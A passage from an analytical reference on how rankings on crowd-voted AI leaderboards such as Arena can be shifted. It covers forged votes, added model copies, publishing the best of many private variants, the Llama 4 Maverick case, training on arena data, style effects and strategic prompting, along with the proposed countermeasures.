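The 19th-placed model jumped 15 places while others with similar ranks moved much less. To find out why, Fleisig and colleagues ran regressions on eleven features of each model, such as its number of battles and its lead over the next model. For both forged votes and added copies, the best predictor was the number of models up to 50 points above the target. A model just below a dense cluster of other models can pass many of them with a small gain in score.

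The regressions cover only 55 models, and the researchers did not check them on new data, so the exact weights mean little. But the main finding follows almost entirely from arithmetic, and it applies to the current leaderboard. Only 34 points separate first and fifteenth place on Arena's Text leaderboard, so a model just below that group would have at least 15 rivals within 50 points. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move in the simulation, partly because they had longer voting records.

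### What happens on a larger leaderboard

Fleisig and colleagues repeated their simulations on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size, manipulating about 10% of the battles each time. The target model rose about the same number of places in each simulation. The number of forged votes needed for a given rise therefore grows roughly in proportion to the total number of battles.

On a leaderboard with about 100,000 votes, the paper's figure for Arena's code and search boards, 2% is 2,000 votes. On a text board with 5 million votes it is 100,000, and on Arena's current 9.2 million it is about 185,000. At the earlier illustrative limit of 50 battles per account, 100,000 votes would require 2,000 accounts. That would take a serious effort, but it isn't impossible for a company with a large marketing budget.

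These are rough estimates, since they extend a trend to 25 or more times the largest dataset tested. The researchers made datasets larger than the original by drawing repeatedly from the same battles, which kept the models and the gaps between them about the same. A real leaderboard gains models as it grows, and they may be closer together. Min and colleagues' results suggest the true share could be lower for some models. Their 20,000 battles, 1.2% of the record, moved low-ranked models by ten places. At that rate, 60,000 votes would be enough on a board with 5 million.

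### When a model leaves

Removing a model can also reorder the ones that remain. Fleisig and colleagues compared the ranking with and without each model family, such as Claude or Llama. Including or excluding one family moved other models up or down by as many as four places. The Claude family had the largest effect, probably because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken part in 14,000 battles, 4,000 more than any other model. Its presence alone lifted six models by one to three places.

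Some of this movement comes from having less data, since removing the same number of battles at random also moved rankings. For 38% of models, adding or removing some single model gave a larger boost than random removal could.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found wider reordering in a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. When they removed the model with the most influence on the overall order, which had taken part in 6.2% of the battles, 28 of the other models changed place, one of them by ten places. There were five changes to the membership of the top ten. But on MT-Bench, which experts judged, removing a model involved in 30.3% of the comparisons changed nothing. Across their datasets, the best predictor of the effect of removing a model was the number of comparisons it had taken part in, though the correlation was only moderate (0.41). They do not report a comparison with random removal,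 so some of the 28 moves may also reflect the smaller dataset.

This can happen without forged votes. A site may retire an old model for ordinary reasons, or a developer may withdraw one of its own. The ranking changes only if the site also removes the model's old battles from the calculation. A developer who could predict the result would have a reason unrelated to a model's quality to keep it listed or retire it.

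### Does harmonic weighting help?

Voting rules used in elections suggest a possible defence. With full ballots, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. The Dowdall or harmonic rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, so lower places add little to a candidate's score. Kiribati has used the Borda count for some elections and Nauru uses the harmonic rule. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, strategic voting and nomination are documented in both countries but seem far less effective in Nauru.

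Fleisig and colleagues adapted the harmonic rule to Bradley-Terry rankings. They first rank the models by how many others each one beats head to head. They then multiply the wins of the model in place r by the weight

w = (1 − β) + β/r.

At β = 0 this is the ordinary method, and at β = 1 it is fully harmonic. They tested it against the attack with ten added copies. They measured agreement with the ordinary ranking using Kendall's tau, which the last column below converts into the number of pairs of models that change order.

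| β | Largest boost (places) | Average boost (places) | Pairs that change order, out of 1,485 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 110 |

The authors prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest boost from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average boost. A setting of 0.5 looks at least as good, since it lowers both the largest and the average boost and changes half as many pairs. The fully harmonic version is worse than 0.75 on every measure, possibly because copies can distort the weights. For example, if the target beats the copied model, ten copies add ten to the number of models the target beats.

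The weights also change what the scores mean. If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, multiplying a model's wins by w adds the natural logarithm of w to its strength. At β = 0.75, the first-ranked model has weight 1 and the second has weight 0.625, which widens the gap between them by about 82 Arena points. Two nearly equal models would then appear far apart, and an attacker who could swap them in the initial head-to-head ranking would also swap their weights. Fleisig and colleagues tested the method only against added copies, so its effect on forged votes is unknown.

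Other aggregation rules deal with copies more directly. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Ranked Pairs, which builds a ranking from head-to-head majorities, keeps the same winner when clones enter an ordinary election. But in the paper's simulations, which gathered results step by step, adding clones still generally increased ranking errors. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a rule that assigns probabilities to models instead of ranking them. Adding models identical to an existing one, or strictly worse, does not change its result for the original models. That would rule out the ten-copy attack, but the site would lose the ordered list that makes a leaderboard easy to read.

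## How much does a developer gain by testing many variants and publishing the best?

A developer can raise its Arena score without forging votes by entering several private variants (versions of a model that the site tests without publishing their results) and releasing the one that visitors liked best. Part of the gain is luck, which would disappear if the site tested the winner again. The rest is real, because the developer has found the version that Arena's visitors prefer. With ten variants and 3,000 votes on each, luck adds at most about ten points, while real differences between the variants can add several times as much.

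### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model under ten codenames. The copies are equally strong, but their scores differ by chance because each faces different opponents, prompts and voters. The average of the ten scores is about right, but the highest score, which belongs to the luckiest copy, is almost certainly too high.

In an appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues work out the size of this error. If a model has received n votes against opponents of about its own strength, the chance variation in its Arena score (one standard deviation) is

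noise ≈ 347 / √n.

That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 points after 1,000. The highest of N such scores exceeds the true score by about

gain ≈ noise × √(2 ln N).

The approximation overestimates the gain, especially for small N. For ten copies with 3,000 votes each, it gives 13.6 points, while the exact average for normally distributed noise is 9.8. The gain grows very slowly with N. Going from ten copies to fifty adds only 4.5 points, because a new copy raises the best score only if it scores higher than every earlier copy.

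Real variants differ in strength as well as luck. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, and 3,000 votes per variant add a sampling error of 6.3 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. On average, 91% of the winner's lead over a typical variant is then real, and the rest is luck.

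| Variants tested | Luck, if all are identical | Luck, if true scores differ | Real gain, if true scores differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.6 points | 1.1 points | 10.8 points |
| 5 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 29.3 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 3.8 | 38.1 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 42.9 |

Luck matters less when the variants differ in actual strength, because a much stronger variant usually wins regardless of luck. The real gain is measured against the average variant and reflects only the preferences of Arena's visitors, so it may not carry over to other uses of the model.

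### Private testing before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues looked for private variants by collecting 5,864 battles from the live site between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. They attributed 27 variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Google had ten and Amazon seven. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models, and none from academic labs on either leaderboard.

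These tests were documented on the live site, not simulated. The attribution depends on the models' answers about their own identity, which the researchers admit is approximate. The three months fell just before Meta's launch, so the count may understate what other developers do before theirs.

The researchers can show that Meta had 27 variants to choose from, but because they could not see the variants' scores, they cannot show that it chose the top scorer or how many points it gained. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and explain that the study began when Cohere suspected Arena of showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

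To estimate the gain, they simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. Their paper gives conflicting results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary of the findings, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text and appendix. These results cannot come from the same curve, because testing more variants cannot lower the expected maximum. A gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and 100 points from ten requires about 65.

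A live test by the same team makes the lower figure more believable. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is closer to the average difference of about 30 points expected if variants had a standard deviation of 27 than to the 73 points expected if it were 65.

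The 17-point gap between the copies is unsurprising. Their confidence intervals imply noise of about 11 points each, so two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The 38-point gap between the different versions would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so some of it is probably real, but two pairs of models are far too few to estimate an average gain.

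### What Arena disputes

In a point-by-point reply, Arena objected that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to give their variants, not on anything measured on the site. Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real battles, and found a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena added that the researchers had confused luck with the choice of a better model, and that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers choose. The Decoder, a news site, quotes Arena as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

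Arena and the paper give similar estimates of how much a developer gains from luck alone. For the best of 50 identical variants, Arena's simulation gives 11 points, the exact calculation gives 14 and the paper's approximation gives 18. The noise formula omits ties between models, which may explain part of the difference.

Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* disagree about whether the remaining gain is a distortion. Arena is right that a variant with a higher true score deserves a higher place. But a developer that tests ten variants also gains on a rival that has ten equally good ones and must choose one without testing them. In another simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one in this way. In the example above, ten tries brought a real gain of 29 points, nearly the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's Text leaderboard in November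 2026. Whether that is fair depends largely on whether every developer has the same opportunity to test variants.

Singh and colleagues believe that Arena told only some developers about private testing. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that larger labs test more because they build more. Arena also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Small labs may not have known about the option even though the policy was public, but the lack of academic variants does not show that Arena refused to test any.

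Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the two scores do not conflict. This overlap is also why the strategy works, because a developer can publish the higher of two statistically indistinguishable scores. In this test, the higher score ranked five places above the other.

Arena also argued that the advantage from luck disappears as new users vote. How fast it disappears depends on whether the site keeps the private votes in the calculation. Suppose ten identical variants get 3,000 private votes each, and the winner starts 9.8 points too high. If the site keeps those votes, the winner is still 5.9 points too high after 2,000 new votes and 1 point too high after 27,000. If the site discards them, the advantage ends immediately.

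The other disputes concern data more than private testing. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the leaderboard, saying it was 40.9%. The paper now gives 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that are only open-weight, which anyone can download but under a more restrictive licence. The total is 38.6%, so little disagreement remains. Arena also rejected the paper's estimate of how much training on Arena data helps, because it came from a fixed set of questions and a judge model.

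### Arena's policy since then

In its reply, Arena planned that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026 applies a "preliminary" label more broadly, to every model that was first tested anonymously. But the policy requires only "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number, and does not specify whether Arena then removes the private votes from the score.

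The same policy allows all developers to test multiple variants, subject to the system's constraints. Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw an unreleased model before the test is complete. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but the April policy includes neither.

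### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they found the model worse than some that ranked below it. This was probably because Meta had entered a different version from the one it had released to the public. The entered version, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "optimized for conversationality".

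On 8 April, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced Arena's response. Arena said that Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy as developers are expected to, and that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the ranked model to appeal to human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review. It said it was adding the downloadable version to the site and would publish that version's results shortly. It also said it was updating its policies to prevent such confusion.

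Arena's April 2026 policy requires a developer that wants a score before its model is public to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. This would prevent a repeat of the Maverick substitution, but a developer can still choose the model it releases from any number of private variants.

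The public record supports the claims that Meta tested many variants and that the ranked model was not the one it released. It does not establish that Meta picked the best of 27, as some accounts say. Maverick's high rank may owe more to tuning for voters' preferences than to chance differences in the variants' scores, but nobody can separate the two effects without the other variants' scores.

### Judging a lead when the number of variants is secret

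An outsider usually doesn't know how many variants a developer tried, and so cannot correct the published score for luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many variants a developer could have tested in secret before its published lead stopped being good evidence that any of those variants beats the rival.

Each extra variant adds more to a developer's chance of a lucky score on an arena than on a benchmark suite, because the variants share less luck there. On a benchmark suite, all variants face the same questions, and close relatives tend to get the same ones wrong. If the choice of questions favors one variant, it favors the others too, so picking the best adds little, and with exact copies it would add nothing. On an arena, each variant gets its own battles and so its own luck. Yang and Chen found almost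 no correlation between the scores of models from the same developer in 135,632 public Arena battles, though they could check only five pairs.

To test a lead of size m, they imagine k hidden variants that are all exactly as good as the rival. The chance that the best of them leads by more than m is

P(lead > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k].

Here ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, and G is the luck that affects all their leads equally, including the rival's luck. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. Once G is fixed, the variants' remaining luck is independent, so the kth power is the chance that none of them leads by more than m. The published lead counts as evidence if the whole expression is at most 5%.

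Yang and Chen use Meta's 27 variants as a reference point. If the correlation between variants is 0.42, a developer testing 27 benefits as much from luck as one testing 19 independent variants, and the lead it needs rises from 1.64 standard errors to 2.8. At a correlation of 0.86, the 27 are equivalent to 5 independent variants, and the lead needed is 2.3 standard errors.

They then applied the method to past results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a benchmark suite for open models that has since closed its original version. They examined 394 claims that a model was better than a neighbouring model from another developer. Only three passed the ordinary 5% test, with no allowance for hidden variants at all. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. For the other 391 claims it makes no difference how many variants anyone tested, because the data could not separate the models in the first place.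 (The published order may still be right.)

The leader on that original version was 2.61 standard errors ahead. If the variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.56, that lead would hold up with as many as 17 hidden variants in the simplest version of the calculation, but with only eight after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. It would hold up with 27 only if the correlation were at least 0.85. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors held up under every adjustment in the main audit with 27 variants.

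The correlation is hard to estimate even when the variants are public. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on two sets of questions. The correlation between variants was about 0.90 across all the questions, but 0.46 for the combined score, which is what a leaderboard ranks. It was lower for the combined score because that score gave equal weight to 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 maths questions. The small maths set produced 91% of the chance variation in the score, and the variants' results were less correlated on it. When the researchers treated the 57 subjects in the larger set as the random sample, instead of the individual questions, the correlation for the combined score rose to 0.92. The choice of what to treat as the random sample, which few readers would notice, can therefore decide whether a lead passes.

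The method also assumes that the developer fixed its list of variants before testing. Its guarantee does not cover a developer that trains new variants in response to earlier results, which private testing makes easy because the developer receives the results and can then enter another variant.

As an illustration, Yang and Chen also fitted scores to the public Arena battles. Most models near the top led the next-ranked model by between 0.04 and 1.4 standard errors. The experimental Maverick ranked in the top ten and led the next model by one standard error, which is too little to count as evidence that it was better, even if Meta had tested no other variant.

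### Entering copies openly

A developer can gain from extra entries even when the site publishes all their scores. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study a developer that enters clones of its own model and cares only about its highest-ranked entry. Each clone gives the developer another chance at a lucky score, so clones help even if votes fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The copies of rival models in the previous section, by contrast, helped because real votes depart from Bradley-Terry.

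Entering copies of the same model raises a developer's chance of first place, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect. Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, each with a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. With ten copies, it is 53%. New entries also change the mix of opponents that every other model faces. This can help or harm the developer, but the effect shrinks as the numbers of models and votes grow. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, adding another copy benefits the developer whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard that matters to the developer.

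One simulation took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores, added between one and five copies of a model, and generated new votes. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. The gains were largest on the Coding, Expert and Multi-turn leaderboards, where pairs of models had met fewer than 30 times on average, and much smaller on the Text leaderboard. Cloning helped models in the crowded middle of the rankings more than the best models, which gained almost nothing, partly because they had few places left to climb.

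To remove the incentive, Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank (YRWR). Each developer submits its models along with a ranking of them. The site calculates scores as usual, then lowers them where necessary so that no model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model, X and Y, and ranks X first. If X scores 1,480 and Y scores 1,495, the site lowers Y to 1,480. If X scores higher, the site changes nothing. The developer's best score is X's score either way, so entering Y gives no extra chance at a high score. The site does not need to know that X and Y are copies, which is useful because it usually cannot inspect a company's models.

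In the simulation, the average gain from cloning fell to about zero under this rule, though a few models still gained up to two places because their opponents changed. The rule can also make the leaderboard more accurate. If developers rank their own models correctly, the largest error in any score cannot increase. The simulated rankings stayed closer to the true order even when developers made a moderate number of mistakes.

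YRWR has two weaknesses when all models arrive together. First, a developer may not know which of its models is better, and a wrong ranking can lower a good model's position no matter how many votes it has. The proposed remedy ignores the developer's ranking of any two models whose confidence intervals no longer overlap. Second, a developer may rank its models dishonestly. If it has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one that could win the open-weight leaderboard, it has reason to rank the open model first so that bad luck for the closed model cannot lower the open model's position. Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard removes that motive, but the same two models may then appear in a different order on different leaderboards.

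The more serious problem arises when models arrive one after another, as they do on Arena. A developer could enter one copy, see its score, then enter a second copy and rank it above the first. Nothing limits the score of the top-ranked copy, so the second copy gets a fresh chance at a high score. By repeating this until one copy gets lucky, the developer recovers the advantage that the rule was meant to remove. The paper leaves this problem open. A site could require developers to rank new entries below old ones, but that would penalise honest developers, whose newer models are usually better.

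The rule also does not address private testing. Hays and colleagues in fact suggest that developers use private tests to learn how to rank their own models, provided the site scores the released model only on fresh votes.

### What the variants cost

The number of variants a developer needs depends mostly on whether the variants' true scores differ. The next table shows how many variants it takes, on average, for the best measured score to exceed the true average by a given amount. It uses the same assumptions as the first table, with 3,000 votes per variant. In the last column, the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

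| Gain in Arena score | Identical variants | Variants that really differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 points (first to second place in November 2026) | 5 | 2 |
| 10 points | 11 | 2 |
| 20 points | about 740 | 4 |
| 34 points (first to fifteenth place) | over 10 million | 12 |

A developer can gain a few points through luck with little effort, but has no realistic chance of gaining many that way. Testing identical copies of a model requires no extra training, but five copies already use 15,000 votes, and the gain will fade as new votes come in. Testing twelve different variants uses 36,000 votes, and most of the gain lasts.

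Training different variants may add little cost. Singh and colleagues note that developers typically finish a project with several candidates, each better at some tasks, and have to choose among them anyway. Making variants on purpose can also require little training. Yang and Chen made 20 variants of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training each variant on at most 32,000 short texts. They did not test the variants on an arena, so nobody knows how much their Arena scores would have differed. Retraining a leading model in a way that voters notice could cost far more, but neither study includes an estimate of that cost.

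Testing is nearly free for the developer, because Arena's visitors supply the votes and the developer pays only to generate the answers. At the highest proprietary-model price in Huang and colleagues' study of forged votes, 3,000 answers of 512 tokens each would cost about $8 per variant, so twelve variants would cost less than $100. The cost would be higher for models that reason at length before they answer, or if some battles ended without a vote.

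Time is a tighter limit. Arena collected about 3 million votes in the roughly two years to April 2025, or about 4,000 a day. The Meta variants for which Singh and colleagues give figures each appeared in 6% to 18% of battles on their busiest sampled days. A variant that appeared in 10% would have needed about a week to collect 3,000 votes. A developer can run many variants at once, but they share the same visitors. Under YRWR, a developer that entered its copies one by one could not run them at the same time and would have to wait for at least 1,000 votes on each before Arena listed it.

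Private testing also provides the developer with data. Arena gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models, to help them improve the models. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of Arena's prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The developer can train its next variants on those prompts.

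## How much does a model gain from questions that suit it?

A model's place on a crowd-voted arena depends on what people ask as well as on how well it answers. A developer can train its model for the questions an arena's visitors ask, which in one experiment raised a small model's win rate on arena-style questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. People who want a model to rise can also ask more of the questions it already answers well. In a simulation of this method, some models rose 15 places even though every vote was honest.

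### Training on arena data

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times. Each run had 1,300 steps of 128 examples, and only the share of examples from Arena battles differed between runs. The other examples came from Cohere's collection of instruction-following, multilingual, maths and coding data.

The team tested each version on the 500 English prompts of Arena-Hard, which come from difficult questions on Arena. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

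| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Against this one opponent, the improvement is equivalent to about 204 points in Arena score, six times the gap between first and fifteenth place on the Text leaderboard in November 2026. The first 30% of arena data brought 154 of those points. But a judge model produced these results, and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the paper's headline gain of 112% for that reason.

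Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models is weak evidence about a model trained on data from the same source as the test. They also didn't train a version on conversations from another site, so part of the gain may come from training on chat data in general.

They take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain is specific to Arena. MMLU is a weak test of this, because a model can become much more useful in conversation without knowing more facts.

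The data requirement is modest, since the 30% mix used at most 50,000 arena examples. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all prompts sent to models on Arena, and Google's received 19.2%. The site had about 4,000 battles a day in its first two years, and at that rate either company could have collected 50,000 prompts in about a month. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley.

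The amount of Arena data a developer can collect also depends on who hosts its models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends it, while one that relies on another company's servers could request only 20% of its models' data. These shares measure what developers could collect, not whether they trained on it. Smaller developers can also download the public set of about 100,000 battles that Fleisig and colleagues used, so their main disadvantage may be that their data is old.

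### How much arena questions repeat

Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025 to see whether one month's questions help with the next month's. Removing duplicates shrank the data by an average of 20%, and by 26.5% in March. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts came up again word for word, or 9% including near-copies.

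More than 90% of the December prompts did not reappear, so a developer would gain little by memorising answers. Any large gain probably comes from learning what kinds of questions visitors ask and what kinds of answers they like.

The mix of questions on Arena changes quickly. English made up more than 80% of prompts at one point in 2023 but little more than half in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena opened a Chinese leaderboard, then fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. A developer with only old data would therefore be training a model for the wrong mix of questions.

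The questions are also an unrepresentative sample of what people want from AI. Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out long documents. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

### Gains from style

Developers can also learn from arena data how visitors like an answer to look and sound. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes on 116 models from compar:IA, the French government's arena. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for model strength and other formatting. That is equivalent to about 30 points in Arena score.

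The figure fell to 11% higher odds, or 18 points, when the analysis also accounted for length and language. Varied vocabulary went with 17% higher odds of winning. Long answers tend to have more bold text, headings and lists, so the effects of these features can't be cleanly separated. In the analysis of formatting alone, bold text went with 30% higher odds of winning in single-turn conversations, but only 7% in conversations with more than one turn. People who continue a conversation may pay less attention to formatting, or they may be asking different things.

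Tone also affects votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a Gemini model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate a 100-point lead would produce. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. When Arena corrected for tone, emoji and formatting, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

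Tone is the closest of these measures to flattery, but its labels only separate cheerful and encouraging answers from dry ones. They do not record whether the model praised bad work or agreed with a user's mistake.

Visitors' tastes can also affect rankings that don't count votes directly. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company launched AutoEvals in July 2026, which rank models using reward models (models that predict which answer people will prefer) built from millions of Arena votes. If those votes favour a style, the reward models may learn to favour it too.

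### Correcting for style

Arena's main answer to this problem is style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which first appeared in August 2024 in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They add a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γz))).

As before, a and b are the models' strengths. For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates the strengths and γ, the effect of style, together.

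The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because a model's answers vary in length from one battle to the next. If models win more often when their answers are unusually long for them, γ is positive. A model that writes at length in every battle then gets a lower strength, because the regression attributes some of its wins to length.

The first version covered length, headings, bold text and lists, and length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

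Style is hard to separate from quality because the two often go together. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, an answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, and voters may like it for the explanation. Style control then removes credit the model deserves. A randomised experiment that changed the presentation while keeping the content the same would measure how much of the effect comes from style, but the published analyses use only observational data on votes.

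Correcting for style can move a model many places. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched on style control on compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th. In rankings built from the researchers' own data, correcting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven capability benchmarks they compared, although many readers would find the corrected leaderboard more believable. The correlation with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.717 to 0.703 across 38 models.

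None of the seven differences was statistically clear, and the Epoch comparison did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. The evidence therefore doesn't show which ranking is better, and the researchers sensibly advise publishing both.

Answer length can still correlate with the ranking after the correction. In *RSI Arena* (2026), an arena with ten models and 795 usable votes, typical answer length correlated at 0.78 with the ordinary scores and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones. Either the correction was too weak or the better models wrote longer answers, and ten models are too few to tell which.

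A developer can also work around style control. It corrects only for the features it includes, so a developer can use others, such as vocabulary. If γ is too high because it includes some credit for quality, a developer could even gain by removing formatting, because the correction would add more to the AI model's score than the few lost votes took away. The same correction also doesn't suit every use. In August 2025, Arena made the uncorrected statistical model the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes on search answers differently.

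### Asking what a model answers well

The second method, which Fleisig and colleagues call strategic prompting, changes the questions rather than the model. They simulated it on the same data as their other attacks. For each target model, they found the language in which it ranked highest, then added as many as 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language.

Adding Hungarian prompts raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place, and adding Croatian ones raised Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. Phi-3 Medium rose 14 places with Scots prompts. Rankings began to change after about 500 added prompts, or 0.5% of the dataset.

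In the two-model example from the start of this reference, A leads B by 400 votes after 10,000 battles. Suppose voters prefer B's answers 70% of the time when they ask in Hungarian. Every 100 Hungarian battles between the two then give B about 70 votes and A about 30, which shortens A's lead by about 40. B needs about 1,000 such battles to draw level, compared with 400 forged votes. In general, if B wins a share p of the battles on some kind of question, each battle is worth 2p − 1 forged votes.

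Strategic prompting therefore needs more votes, but the voters don't have to recognise either model. This removes the need for a classifier, the main expense in Huang and colleagues' estimate for a site with no defences. A strict ban on repeated prompts would do little to stop this, since a voter only has to think of new questions.

The 15-place gains are probably overestimates, for much the same reason as the gains from adding copies of a model. Fleisig and colleagues accepted any language with at least 20 battles. Filling 10,000 slots from 20 battles repeats each one 500 times, including any results due to luck. In their regressions, having few battles in the chosen language was the strongest predictor of a large gain. Models may really differ more in rare languages, but luck would produce the same pattern.

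The researchers also grouped prompts by whether they involved complexity, creativity, specialist knowledge or maths, and still moved models by up to 14 places. This test is more convincing because these groups are probably much larger than the Scots group, so luck should affect the result less.

The 45-place rise from combining favourable prompts with added copies of another model is an outlier. Only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places this way, and chance in both methods affects the result.

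The manipulation cost grows with the number of votes on the leaderboard, as it does for the other attacks, though prompting became slightly easier as the simulated dataset grew. On Arena's current Text leaderboard, the same 0.5% would be about 46,000 prompts, and the full 10% would be more than 900,000.

### Why a fraud filter misses it

This method works because the target model usually does well on the chosen questions, so the voter doesn't have to favour it when its answer is worse. The voter reads two answers and votes for the better one, as users are asked to do. Arena's filter for anomalous voters is meant to catch arbitrary votes, and these are not arbitrary.

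This kind of manipulation can be detected only from the questions. A site might notice a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts, but a campaign of creative writing prompts in English would be much harder to spot. Ordinary changes in the audience can also be as large as the simulated attack, which added about 10% to the dataset. For example, the share of Chinese prompts more than doubled by March 2024, apparently for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

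The damage can outlast the leaderboard because, as Fleisig and colleagues point out, researchers reuse arena prompts to test later models. A prompt set collected during such a campaign would favour models that resemble the target.

### Where improvement ends

Arena argued in its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* that any sizeable boost "has to come from substantial model improvements". This is partly right when the boost comes from training. A model that gives Arena's visitors answers they prefer has improved for those visitors, and a developer that makes its model better at Hungarian deserves the votes of Hungarian speakers.

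A reasonable test is whether the gain persists when a different group of people asks the questions. Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the uncorrected rankings of compar:IA and Arena across the 49 models that appear on both sites, so rankings carry over to a fair degree. A model could still suit one group much better than another, and nobody has published this test for a model trained on arena data. If a developer releases a different version from the one it tuned, as Meta did with Maverick, its users never get the improvement.

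Strategic prompting fails outright because the model has not changed. But it is hard to say who did something wrong. A Hungarian speaker who asks questions in Hungarian is the kind of visitor an arena wants. A thousand such visitors are a campaign only if somebody sent them to move the ranking, and their votes look the same either way.

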